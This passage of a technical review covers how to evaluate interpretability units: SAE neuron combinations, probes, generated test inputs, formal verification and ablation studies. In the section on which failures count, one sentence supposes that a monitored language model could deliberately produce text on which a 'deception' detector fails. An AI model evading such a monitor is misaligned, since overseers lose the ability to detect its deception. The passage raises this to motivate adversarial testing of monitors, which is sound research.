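The number of neurons also limits how many concepts an SAE can tell apart. A given set of neurons has only one common activation region, so two different concepts cannot both match the same set exactly. If each concept uses at most k of the d available neurons, the number of concepts is at most

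C(d, 1) + C(d, 2) + … + C(d, k)

where C(d, j) is the number of ways to choose j neurons out of d. With 100 neurons used singly or in pairs, this is 100 + 4,950 = 5,050. To describe a million concepts takes a million neurons if each concept needs its own, but by this count only 182 if combinations of up to three are allowed.

These are counts of descriptions, and different descriptions may have the same region. Suppose 100 neurons lie on a line and each is active above its own threshold. A pair is active exactly where its higher-threshold neuron is active, so the 5,050 descriptions have only 100 distinct regions. In a Top-K SAE, a combination with more than K members is never active.

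Proving that a small combination exists does not make it easy to find. Finding the fewest boundaries whose common region separates two sets of points is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *Learning convex polyhedra with margin* (2018) proves that even getting close to the minimum is hard. *NP-Completeness of the Three-Dimensional Polyhedral Separation Problem* (2026) proves that finding the exact minimum is already hard in three dimensions, although a fast algorithm exists for two.

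### Combinations in trained SAEs

The theorems do not show whether training produces the right boundaries, and an SAE's training objective does not refer to human concepts. Zhang and colleagues tested trained SAEs on clusters of points in the plane, on the ten Imagenette classes, and on Yelp sentences labelled with the star rating of the review they came from. For each concept, they ranked an SAE's neurons by F1, combined the best N, with N at most 20 on the real data, and measured the combination's F1 on test data.

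This shortcut avoids the hard search for an optimal combination. On the synthetic data, an exhaustive search found combinations with fewer neurons and only slightly different F1 scores.

The effect of shape is clearest in the synthetic set with eight separate clusters. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single neuron in a ReLU SAE had an F1 of 0.405, and a combination of seven reached 0.887. In a Top-K SAE, F1 rose from 0.441 with one neuron to 0.958 with three. These figures come from the best of ten random starts. Scores varied substantially between starts, but the average scores followed the same general pattern.

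One boundary is enough to separate a cluster on the outside, and in some SAEs a single neuron did so perfectly. But in the ReLU SAE that gave the figures above, the best single neuron scored only 0.475 on the outer cluster, while three together scored 0.996. A suitable boundary existed, but training had not produced a neuron that used it. So if a concept needs several neurons in a particular SAE, that is not evidence that its shape requires them.

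A linear classifier helps to distinguish these explanations. It uses one boundary that can be placed anywhere, so its accuracy indicates what a single ReLU neuron could achieve. On Imagenette, the easiest class for a linear classifier was the tench, a freshwater fish, with an error rate of about 1 in 100,000. Yet in one ReLU SAE, the best neuron for tench had an F1 of only 0.446, and using five neurons raised this only to 0.768.

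Across all of Imagenette, the linear classifier had an F1 of about 0.998, compared with 0.752 for the best ReLU combinations and 0.897 for the best Top-K ones. The comparison favours the classifier, which was fitted to the labels and scored on the same data. But the gap is probably too large for that to be the only cause, so the low SAE scores mostly reflect which boundaries the SAEs learned. Someone who saw only those scores might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent the classes cleanly.

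Shape and training can both contribute to the error. On a second synthetic set, in which clusters partly overlap, boundaries constructed by hand had an error of 0.0142, compared with the 0.0235 reported earlier for the best trained ReLU SAE. About 60% of the error would therefore remain with the hand-made boundaries.

On Yelp, three ReLU neurons raised F1 for one-star sentences only from 0.541 to 0.590. The labels are probably part of the reason. Each sentence is given the rating of its whole review, so a remark such as "we arrived at seven" can appear under any number of stars. A better SAE or more neurons won't separate nearly identical sentences that have different labels.

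Adding a neuron to a combination can remove wrong inputs from the region, but it can also remove instances of the concept. In very sparse SAEs, where few neurons are active on any input, different neurons often cover different parts of a concept, so combining them lowers recall and F1 typically falls from the start. At intermediate sparsity, F1 rises for the first few neurons and then declines. In dense SAEs, the regions are broad and overlap heavily, so F1 rises slowly over many neurons. On the real data, the rank correlation between the average number of active neurons per input and the best number of neurons to combine was between 0.76 and 0.82.

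SAE width had a less consistent effect. At similar sparsity, wider ReLU SAEs tended to need smaller combinations, with a rank correlation of −0.68 on Imagenette and −0.40 on Yelp. The Yelp figure varied greatly between concepts. Width had almost no effect for Top-K SAEs.

### Why Top-K neurons escape the limits

For 13 of the 15 Imagenette and Yelp concepts, the best ReLU score came from a combination of neurons. But when Zhang and colleagues compared ReLU and Top-K SAEs, a single Top-K neuron scored best for 12 of the 15. The theorem that one neuron can do no more than one flat boundary allows doesn't rule this out, because it covers only ReLU neurons. A Top-K neuron must also be among the K neurons with the highest values to activate, which can remove a piece from the middle of its region.

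A Top-K neuron can even separate the concept from the other data when the concept is in two pieces. Take three neurons with scores 1, x − 0.25 and 3.75 − x, and let K be 2. The first neuron is inactive only when both other scores exceed 1, which happens when x is between 1.25 and 2.75. At x = 2, for example, the other scores are both 1.75, so the first neuron is inactive. At x = 0 and x = 4, one of the other scores is 3.75 and the other is −0.25, so the first neuron ranks second and is active. The range where it is inactive contains all of the other data and none of the concept, so the neuron separates the concept perfectly.

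However, the neuron approximates the concept badly. It is also active from −5 to 0, from 4 to 5 and on two short stretches in the middle, which gives an approximation error of 0.65.

A ReLU neuron with the same scores would be active everywhere. Competition can only shrink the region where a neuron is active. Removing non-examples from that region reduces the error, while removing instances of the concept increases it. Here, competition removes only non-examples.

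The better score therefore comes with a drawback for interpretation. The first neuron's own score is the same for every input, so the region where it is active depends entirely on the other two neurons. If a researcher deleted one of them, the first neuron would become active everywhere, although its own weights had not changed. A label for a Top-K neuron therefore describes the neuron's behavior alongside the particular neurons it competes with.

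*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes how an SAE's design determines the shapes of its neurons' regions. ReLU neurons and JumpReLU neurons, which have a learned threshold, both have flat boundaries. In the basic Top-K design, a neuron's region is a union of flat-sided wedges that meet at a common corner, so this design suits concepts that lie in different directions from that corner.

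To test the effect of these shapes, they placed six round clusters around a centre at 60-degree intervals, alternately at distances 1 and 3. They trained several types of SAE on the points and looked at the five neurons with the highest F1 for a cluster. ReLU neurons reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that ReLU SAEs fail to capture concepts that a flat boundary cannot separate from others.

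Their conclusion holds for single neurons but not for combinations. An inner cluster lies inside the triangle formed by the three outer ones, so no single boundary can isolate it. Three boundaries could isolate it almost perfectly, with one against each neighbouring outer cluster and one against everything on the far side of the centre. Even the limit of 0.5 is not purely geometric, because one boundary can cut off an inner cluster along with just one outer neighbour, which gives a precision of about 0.5, a recall of about 1 and an F1 of about 0.67.

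Hindupur and colleagues also designed an alternative, SpaDE, in which each neuron has a reference point and is active on inputs that are close to it compared with the other neurons' reference points. Its best neurons had an F1 of 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster. On DINOv2 activation vectors for Imagenette, it had neurons with an F1 of 1 for four of the ten classes, including tench. But SpaDE neurons can become so specialised that they cover only part of a concept, and the region where each one is active depends on the other neurons, as it does with Top-K.

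### Cones of directions

A different geometric approach is to test whether an SAE's directions can be added together to produce the direction of a human concept. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, define a concept cone as all the vectors that can be made by adding a set of directions with weights of zero or more. They took human concept directions from concept bottleneck models, which predict labelled concepts and then use those predictions to choose a class. They then measured coverage, which is how much of each human concept direction a sparse mixture of SAE directions could reproduce.

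The cone of a neuron combination, which is a set of mixtures, can look very different from its region, which is a set of inputs. Suppose two neurons in the plane have zero bias, with one pointing along 0 degrees and the other along 30. Their cone is the 30-degree wedge between these directions. But each neuron is active on inputs within 90 degrees of its own direction, so both are active on a wedge 150 degrees wide, from −60 to 90. A concept direction can therefore lie inside the cone even when the combination is active on many inputs that lack the concept.

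High coverage, like detection, is easy to get. Three directions spaced evenly around a plane can be combined, using nonnegative weights, to produce every vector in it, so their cone covers any concept. Rocchi and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared trained SAEs with random, untrained ones. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, coverage was 0.91 for the random SAE and 0.01 for the trained one.

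The other measures favoured the trained SAE. A linear prediction from its activations explained 76% of the variance in the human concept scores, compared with 20% for the random SAE. This shows that the trained SAE's activations contain the information, but the prediction can use all the neurons at once, so it doesn't show that any single neuron or small combination separates a concept.

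## Testing a unit on inputs unlike the data

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are more than 10^362,000 such pictures, too many to test them all. To find out how a unit behaves on inputs unlike the probe data, an evaluator can test it on every input in a much smaller space, choose inputs that differ from the data in a useful way, or prove something about its behaviour in a limited region of the input space.

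### Checking every token in a vocabulary

A language model's vocabulary is small enough to list. Zhang and colleagues recorded which of the 168,964 tokens in Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary that contain only English letters, with or without a leading space, activate each SAE neuron. They could check from the spelling whether a token begins with "b", so they needed no annotators.

The language model Claude Haiku 5.5 also wrote a rule of at most 20 words for each neuron matched to a letter, based on 30 tokens that activate the neuron and 30 that don't. In a separate query, it used only that rule to pick out the tokens that satisfy it. For the neuron matched to "b", the rule had an F1 of 0.93 on a held-out sample but only 0.55 on the whole test vocabulary, the 20% of tokens set aside for testing.

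Overfitting can't explain the gap, because neither score used tokens that Haiku had seen. The difference is that the held-out sample contained a fixed number of tokens from each group, while most of the vocabulary lies outside the neuron's region. Suppose that a region holds one token in 16, and that a rule accepts 95% of the tokens inside it and 10% of those outside. With equal numbers from both groups, its F1 is 0.93. In the true proportions, the wrongly accepted tokens outnumber the rightly accepted ones by about three to two, and F1 drops to 0.55. (I.e. these invented shares are enough to reproduce both scores.)

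The sample also distorted comparisons between descriptions. For regions wider than their letter, "contains the letter" scored 0.78 on balanced samples, compared with 0.56 for the letter itself. On the whole vocabulary, all the descriptions scored between 0.55 and 0.65.

Reweighting the sample would correct the proportions without a full list, but a full list also shows where the mistakes are. Each letter's neuron was active on 25–90% of the tokens with that letter in second place, but on only 3–27% of the tokens with it in neither of the first two places. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that these neurons track something like "the letter near the start". Most of the tokens that the neurons missed were not English. For instance, the neuron for "b" missed Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber".

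Even this list is complete only in a narrow sense, because the text before a token also affects the unit. Every token here followed two lines in a fixed format, such as "tartan has the first letter: T". A list of just the ordered pairs of these tokens would have about 29 billion entries.

### Rejecting unseen inputs and keeping the concept

For most concepts, an evaluator can't list every input but can add kinds of input that the data lack. Zhang and colleagues did this with the artificial activation vectors described earlier. For photographs and review sentences, they kept a vector only if a flat boundary could separate it from all the real ones. This guarantees that the vector lies outside every concept in the data, but it also excludes test points between real examples, where mistakes are probably more likely.

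The neuron combinations excluded nearly all unseen points. When these points made up 20% of the total, the selected regions included 2.2% of them for Imagenette, 0.6% for Yelp and 1.05% for the synthetic data with overlapping concepts.

On the synthetic data, raising the share of unseen points to 80% cut the proportion wrongly included to about 0.04% (calculated from the reported errors), but it also increased the error on seen data, as described earlier.

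Suppose adding a neuron to a combination would exclude another 1% of the unseen points, but also exclude concept examples that make up 2% of the seen data. If unseen points are 20% of all points, adding the neuron raises the overall error by 0.8 × 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.014. If they are 80%, it lowers the overall error by 0.004, so a judge who looks only at that error will add the neuron and lose those examples.

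The shape of the concepts doesn't force this trade-off. Zhang and colleagues constructed boundaries by hand that had a total error of 0.0033 in the 80% setting. Even if all the mistakes fell on seen data, the error there would be at most 1.7%, compared with 4.3% for the trained ReLU SAE. The trained SAEs lacked neurons with equally good boundaries. Adding unseen points also didn't lead to the selection of neurons that fit the seen concepts more tightly.

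Low error on unseen points is weak evidence of robustness, and Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting it separately from accuracy on seen data. They also treat detecting a concept left out of training as a separate ability.

### Breaking the correlations in the data

A more realistic test than random vectors is to separate a concept from the things that usually accompany it, for example by showing a horse on a beach instead of in a pasture. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested directions in this way for 148 kinds of object in the image classifier ResNet-50. They found each direction by training a linear probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without it. On new pictures, the probes were right 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

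Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then trained a second set of probes without any pictures of the object. For "horse", they used as positive examples 50 pictures without horses that the first probe had misclassified as containing one. The second probes still identified the real objects with 74% accuracy. The directions of the first and second probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". They conclude that much of the original probes' accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the objects.

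The experiment shows that a probe can be fairly accurate even when trained without any examples of its concept, but it is weaker evidence about what the original probes tracked. The false positives are by definition pictures that score high on the original direction, so a probe trained to distinguish them from other pictures will tend to recover that direction, whatever it tracks. A noisy horse detector that did not respond to pastures would also produce false positives, and a probe trained on them could resemble the original detector.

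In a second test, which avoids this problem, the researchers replaced the background of each test picture with a random picture that didn't contain the object, and measured accuracy again. They also measured how much of the positive evidence for the object came from the part of the picture where the object was. The table compares five ways of finding a direction. "Position ignored" means the probe gives a feature the same weight wherever it appears in the picture.

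| Type of direction | Accuracy | Accuracy with new backgrounds | Share of positive evidence on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Difference of averages | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 |
| Fitted to object outlines | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
| Linear classifier, position ignored | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Fitted to object outlines, position ignored | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |

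The classifiers had the highest ordinary accuracy, but the directions fitted to outlines did best once the backgrounds changed. Maps of the evidence suggested that some classifiers were using cues other than the object itself. The one for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the picture, possibly to detect sky.

Some of the drop may instead come from the pasted background shifting every picture's activations the same way. A fixed threshold could then put most of the pictures on one side, even though the direction still ranks them well. Computing AUROC on the altered pictures would show whether this happened.

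The researchers' third measure is less useful. It is 1 minus the average absolute cosine between the concept's direction and the change in activations when someone flips a picture, adds noise, removes the colour or swaps the background. Every method scored above 0.9. But in a space with about 100,000 dimensions, roughly the size of this layer, a random direction that tracks nothing would score about 0.997, higher than most of the probes, because it is nearly perpendicular to any given change.

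More training data helped the classifiers but not the directions found by subtracting averages. If 99 of 100 horse pictures contain grass, the one without grass barely changes the average, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit that picture. Researchers who subtract averages to find directions, as is common with language models, can't rely on a few unusual examples to remove a misleading correlation.

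### Generating inputs from a label

An image generator can produce pictures that no collection contains. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) used one to score neuron labels in *CoSy*. They gave the label to a text-to-image model, ran the generated pictures through the network, and compared the neuron's activations on them with its activations on a control set of natural pictures. One score is AUROC, with the generated pictures as positives and the control pictures as negatives. The other is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the activations on the control set.

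In a test on output neurons, whose correct labels are known, the method gave correct labels an average AUROC of 0.98–0.99 across four networks and random labels 0.44–0.49. Generated pictures activated these neurons slightly more than natural pictures of the same class.

Some labelling methods did almost as well on hidden neurons. In ResNet-50, labels from CLIP-Dissect had an average AUROC of 0.95, while labels from MILAN, an older method, scored 0.44. *LINE* (2026), which has a language model write and revise labels, uses *CoSy* as a benchmark.

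An AUROC of 0.95 can be compatible with the human ratings in *Beyond Top Activations*, because the two scores measure different things. No labelling method there had an average correlation above 0.18 on ResNet-50. If the neuron that is active only on pets is labelled "dog", the generated pictures of dogs all activate it. If 5% of the control pictures show pets, the generated pictures rank above 95% of the controls and tie with the rest, which gives an AUROC of 0.975. The correct label, "pet", gets the same score. "Animal" scores lower because some of the generated animals don't activate the neuron. The method can therefore detect a label that is too broad, but not one that is too narrow.

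Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this weakness to incomplete labels. The prompt specifies what one set of pictures should show, but nobody has checked which other pictures also contain the concept, so an evaluator can't tell what share of the pictures that activate the neuron match the label. In their missing-labels test, the difference in average activation fell for only 59.8% of real units, so this measure, like AUROC, is biased towards narrow labels. If people or a model such as SigLIP labelled the control pictures as well, an evaluator could compute F1.

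The generator can also cause a low score. MILAN often produces labels such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard to draw, and Kopf and colleagues think this probably explains much of MILAN's poor result. Generators may also lack concepts absent from their training data.

A generator is more useful for making unusual pictures than typical ones. *CoSy* worked best with close-up prompts for objects, but these mostly test a unit on clear examples. Pictures of horses in car parks and of pastures without horses would be a better test of whether a "horse" unit responds to pastures.

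### Proofs and counterexamples

No matter how many pictures an evaluator generates, the ones in between remain untested. Formal verification covers every input in a chosen region at once. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, a verifier searches the region for an input that violates a stated property, and either returns a counterexample or proves that none exists.

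A proof can cover infinitely many inputs with very little arithmetic. The activation vector (0.67, 1.57, 0) has a projection of 1.66 onto the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the start of this report. If each entry of the activation vector can change by up to 0.1, the projection can fall by at most 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.8) = 0.14, to 1.52. With a threshold of 1, the unit is active on all of these vectors.

For a claim about pictures, the verifier has to carry such bounds through every earlier layer. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that verification is NP-hard in general but the tools have improved rapidly. Exact methods are still intractable for realistic networks, according to *FAME* (2026), so verifiers often use bounds that are wider than the true range of values. A proof from these wider bounds is valid, but a proof may fail only because the bounds are too loose.

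Researchers most often verify local robustness, which means that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a small distance of a given one. The same idea works for a unit, and it doesn't require a formula for "dog", which nobody can write. If a person has labelled a picture as a dog, every picture that looks identical to it also shows a dog. A verifier can prove that the unit is active on all of those pictures by bounding its activation over them, but the proof doesn't cover pictures of a different dog.

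In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) tried to prove more general statements, such as "whenever the classifier predicts 'truck', the concept 'wheels' is more strongly present than 'ears'". They measured how strongly each concept was present using CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a caption. They fitted a linear map from the classifier's activation vectors to CLIP's, then compared the mapped vector with CLIP's directions for the two words. The map was imperfect, explaining about 79% of the variance. Any proof therefore concerns CLIP's version of the concepts, as approximated by this map.

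Mangal and colleagues checked the statements within boxes in activation space rather than for all inputs. Most possible inputs are not meaningful pictures, and checking them usually produces uninformative failures. Ideally, one would check all realistic pictures and no others, but no one knows how to describe that set mathematically. The simplest box for "truck" ran from the lowest to the highest value that each entry of the activation vector took on pictures classified as trucks. A second version used only correctly classified pictures, and a third divided each class into smaller boxes (11 for "truck" and 10 for "car") according to which neurons were active.

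Because the last part of the classifier was a single linear layer, checking each statement took at most a few seconds. The violations became smaller as the boxes shrank, and some statements held in some of the smallest boxes. Two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes had no violations, but each contained only a single point, so a proof there is no stronger than an ordinary test.

When the researchers checked CLIP itself, they found a counterexample to every statement in every box they tried. From the average vector of a class, these boxes extended 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations in each of 512 dimensions. The largest violation grew from about 0.3 in the smallest boxes to about 6 in the largest.

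A box describes realistic pictures poorly in so many dimensions. If the 512 entries were independent and normally distributed, the chance that a picture's vector fell inside even the largest of these boxes would be about 1 in 20 billion. Real entries are not independent, so the true figure will differ, but a box can still leave out most real pictures and include combinations of values that no picture produces. A proof for the box applies to every picture whose vector falls inside it, but a counterexample found in the box may not correspond to any picture.

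Another approach is to verify rules between concepts. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) describes how to check that a model never predicts both "black wings" and "white wings". This is easier because the rules are explicit logic. But a model that labels every white wing black would also satisfy the rule, so the proof shows that the concept predictions are consistent with each other, not that they are correct.

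Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose attaching linear concept detectors to a trained network and searching for the smallest change to a real picture that breaks such a rule, for example "if it is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". Replacing "and" and "if" with smooth functions lets existing attack methods do the search. They object that Mangal and colleagues' method inherits CLIP's imprecision about similar shapes, such as circles and octagons, and that it examines only one layer, although simple concepts may appear in earlier ones.

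Their short position paper has no experiments, so the gains in robustness they hope for remain untested. A broken rule also doesn't show which part of the network is at fault. The stop-sign output may be wrong, or the detector for red may have fired on a grey sign. To count the result against a particular unit, someone has to look at the altered picture and decide which concepts it shows.

### Which failures count against a unit

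Mangal and colleagues report that violations often came from noise in the regions they had chosen. They have a good reason to discount many failures, because a unit's response to a vector that no picture produces is irrelevant to a claim about pictures.

But adversarial pictures are still meaningful. A photograph of a stop sign with changes too small to see still shows a stop sign, and anyone can label it. If a "stop sign" unit goes inactive on it, the unit has made an ordinary mistake. Dankworth and Schwalbe are right to treat such cases as evidence, and Mangal and colleagues' argument doesn't exclude them.

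Inputs such as random static are harder cases. A camera or an attacker could produce them, but they don't look like anything recognizable. A person can still label them, because static clearly doesn't show a dog, so a "dog" unit's activation on static is an error. Such errors matter most when someone may choose the inputs on purpose. For instance, if a "deception" unit is used to monitor a language model, a model or user trying to avoid detection has a reason to produce the texts on which the unit fails.

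Few units would meet a standard that allows no counterexamples. A report is more informative if it gives the size of the change the search needed to make the unit fail and how often the search succeeded from different starting pictures. A unit that fails only after a picture is visibly damaged matches its concept much better than one that fails after an invisible change, even if both have the same F1 on the probe data.

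## Checking whether the network uses the unit as the concept

Suppose someone adds a neuron to a trained dog classifier, gives it the same weights as the classifier's best dog neuron, and leaves its output unconnected. The copy is active on the same inputs as the original, so it gets the same score on any data and has the same approximation error. But deleting it cannot change any prediction. Trained networks contain less extreme cases. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can carry leftover information from earlier processing that later layers never use.

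Freiesleben therefore sets two conditions for a part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active on instances of the concept, and removing or manipulating it must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can't solve ordinary sums without it.

A unit that is always active and that the whole network depends on would meet both conditions, as stated, for addition and for every other concept the network has learned. To rule out such units, the unit must also stay inactive when the concept is absent, and removing it must leave unrelated abilities mostly intact.

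### Removing units from image networks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, switched off units one at a time and measured the accuracy for each class separately. One of their networks sorted pictures into 365 kinds of place and had a unit that responded to beds. Without this unit, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 percentage points. These losses barely change overall accuracy, because even a 50-point loss in one of 365 equally common classes lowers the average by only 0.14 points.

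Freiesleben still considers these effects small, putting the typical loss for a class at about 8% and treating the 50% loss as extreme. Freiesleben therefore infers that removing all 37 ResNet units that match "airplane" would probably do little harm to airplane recognition.

If several units share a role, removing one has little effect because the others compensate, so we learn almost nothing about the effect of removing them all. Zhou and colleagues tested groups by repeatedly removing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

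Bau and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2020 scene classifier, which distinguished ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy. Removing the four most important of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer reduced accuracy to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers instead kept those 20 units and removed the other 492, accuracy was still 77.7%.

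Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as the share of performance that disappears when a component is removed, and a sufficiency score as the share that remains when everything else is replaced. Removing the 20 units lowers accuracy from 81.4% to 53.5%, so their necessity calculated from raw accuracy is only 0.34 (1 − 53.5/81.4). But guessing alone gives 50% accuracy. Of the 31.4 percentage points above chance, removing the units loses 27.9 and keeping only those units preserves 27.7, so both scores are close to 0.9.

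Bau and colleagues chose units for their effect on how a scene classifier recognizes ski resorts, and then found that the top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. These units clearly matter for ski resorts, but that doesn't yet confirm their labels. The classifier has no output for "snow", so we can see its use of snow only in how it classifies scenes that contain it.

An image generator allows a more direct test because it draws trees. In a generator trained on pictures of churches, researchers ranked the units of one layer by how well they matched "tree" and removed the top 20. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed and the generator filled in walls that the trees had hidden. The researchers had matched the units to "tree" before removing them, and the match correctly predicted the effect. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units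 must also help to draw trees. This evidence supports a claim about a group of units much better than a claim that any one unit represents trees.

### GPT-4's labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested both conditions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, using the labels that GPT-4 had written for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of all the labels.

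The observational test takes a label to mean that the neuron's activation is above zero on every string the label covers and on no others. To find misses, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases covered by each label and write a sentence around each one. To find false alarms, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. In a manual check, over 95% of the sentences were valid, and the researchers excluded incorrect and ambiguous ones.

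On average, recall was 0.64, precision 0.50 and F1 0.56. (Huang and colleagues, like Oikarinen and colleagues, swap the names "precision" and "recall".) Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's labels contained real information. As with the balanced samples of Gemma tokens, precision may be quite different in ordinary text.

Some of the mistakes suggest better labels. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to days that followed the word "on", but not to "Thursday" at the start of a sentence. It also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". Another neuron, labelled "small or minor changes", responded about as strongly to major changes.

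The intervention test checks whether the model uses the neuron in the way the label implies. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model outputs 2024. The researchers then run the model on "The year after 2000 is", record the neuron's activation, and set the neuron to that value while the model processes the 2023 prompt. If the model uses the neuron to represent the year, the output should change to 2001. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the output changes as expected.

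Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron had this effect. They therefore grouped neurons whose labels concerned the same broad concept, such as numbers, verbs or locations, and wrote two tasks for each concept. One was to complete "The capital of Canada is". Each task had at least 30 possible fillers, all of which GPT-2 XL handled correctly, and 256 pairs of prompts. The researchers then exchanged the values of a growing share of the neurons, starting from the top of one of three rankings:

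- a random order
- GPT-4's confidence that the label fits
- how strongly each neuron was active on the concept's tokens and inactive on others

On most tasks, GPT-4's ranking did no better than the random one. It did somewhat better for numbers, but still far worse than the activation ranking, which was clearly the best throughout. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons under the activation ranking accounted for 80% of the effect. These results count against the labels, but not against the idea that neurons which track a concept also help the network use it. The activation ranking had an advantage, though, because it was based on the test inputs. And 20% of a layer in GPT-2 XL is more than a thousand neurons, so the result doesn't support claims about single neurons.

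### A concept that is present but unused

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, split the question into four tests, based on conditions that the philosopher Jerry Fodor set for concepts. (In programming, a "unit test" checks one small part of a system. The term has nothing to do with neurons.) The researchers drew simple pictures in 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined a layout, a shape and a type of edge. A "dax", for example, is made of smooth ovals arranged horizontally. They tested five image networks and used linear classifiers to read the class and its attributes from the final activations.

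- *Grounding*: does the predicted class change correctly when one attribute of the picture changes? The networks were right about 98% of the time.
- *Type*: does a probe for "horizontal" also work in combinations it was not trained on? Probes trained on a single class per attribute value were right about 75% of the time, and those trained on more classes did better.
- *Modularity*: can one remove the layout from the activations and leave the shape and edge readable? This largely worked.
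- *Causality*: after the layout has been removed, does the classifier confuse classes that differ only in layout? It should, but every network failed this test, and the classifier's accuracy on layout stayed far above chance.

The last two results, that the layout seemed to be gone and that the classifier still used it, are compatible if the activations encode the layout twice. Suppose two entries of the activation vector are both 1 for horizontal pictures and both −1 for vertical ones. Deleting the first entry stops a probe that reads only that entry from telling the layouts apart, but it doesn't affect a classifier that reads only the second. The probe's direction can therefore separate the two layouts perfectly even though the classifier uses a different direction.

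Lovering and Pavlick caution that their results may be due to the removal method and not only to the networks. The method finds a direction that distinguishes the attribute and subtracts each activation vector's projection onto that direction. Repeating this step to remove more directions damaged all the attributes, including those meant to be kept.

Removing a direction can also have effects unrelated to the concept. For example, removing the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the earlier activation vector (0.67, 1.57, 0) leaves about (−0.32, 0.24, 0). Those neurons are ReLUs, so no input could produce the negative entry. If the network's answer changes, the cause may be the missing concept or the impossible activation. Inserting a single neuron's value from another input avoids impossible values for that neuron, but it can still create the unnatural combinations that Grant and colleagues described.

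### What activates a feature and what it promotes

More recent work on SAE features examines both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. Neither description is adequate alone, but together they suggest that the feature promotes the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

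One study compared the usual method, in which a language model describes the inputs that activate a feature most, with two methods based on the feature's effect on the output. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores, then lists the tokens whose scores the feature raises or lowers most. The second amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change. In both, a language model then writes a description from the list of tokens.

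Each description went through two tests. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. This test is easy to pass, since both "dog" and "animal" could pass for a neuron that responds to pets. For the output test, a judge model received three sets of texts, one written with the feature amplified and two written with different random features amplified. It had to pick the set that fitted the description, and guessing would succeed a third of the time.

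Descriptions based on inputs generally did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Combining all three sources beat using any one alone on both tests, except that a more elaborate input-based method still led on the input test. Even the best combinations passed the output test only about 66% of the time for residual stream features and 45–50% of the time for MLP layer features.

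Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read and compared the input and output descriptions of 100 features. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. The output description was a more general version of the input description for 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together for another 23%, and they had no clear relation for 13%. Freiesleben's conditions assume that the same concept appears on both the input and output sides, but this isn't true of many features.

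Output-side evidence can reveal inputs that activate a unit but were missing from the data. Some SAE features are called "dead" because nothing in a large body of text activates them. Researchers built prompts for 1,850 such features from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in MLP layers, usually with a single token at the start of a text.

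In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured how often the same feature both reflects the input and affects the output, using 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models. The input score is the share of a feature's most activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens it promotes most. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of a promoted token after a neutral prompt. Features with high input scores were mostly in early layers, those with high output scores were mostly in late layers, and few features scored high on both.

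One feature in an early layer was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was nearly zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" repeatedly, as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in a later layer that promotes "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately produced coherent sentences about hair.

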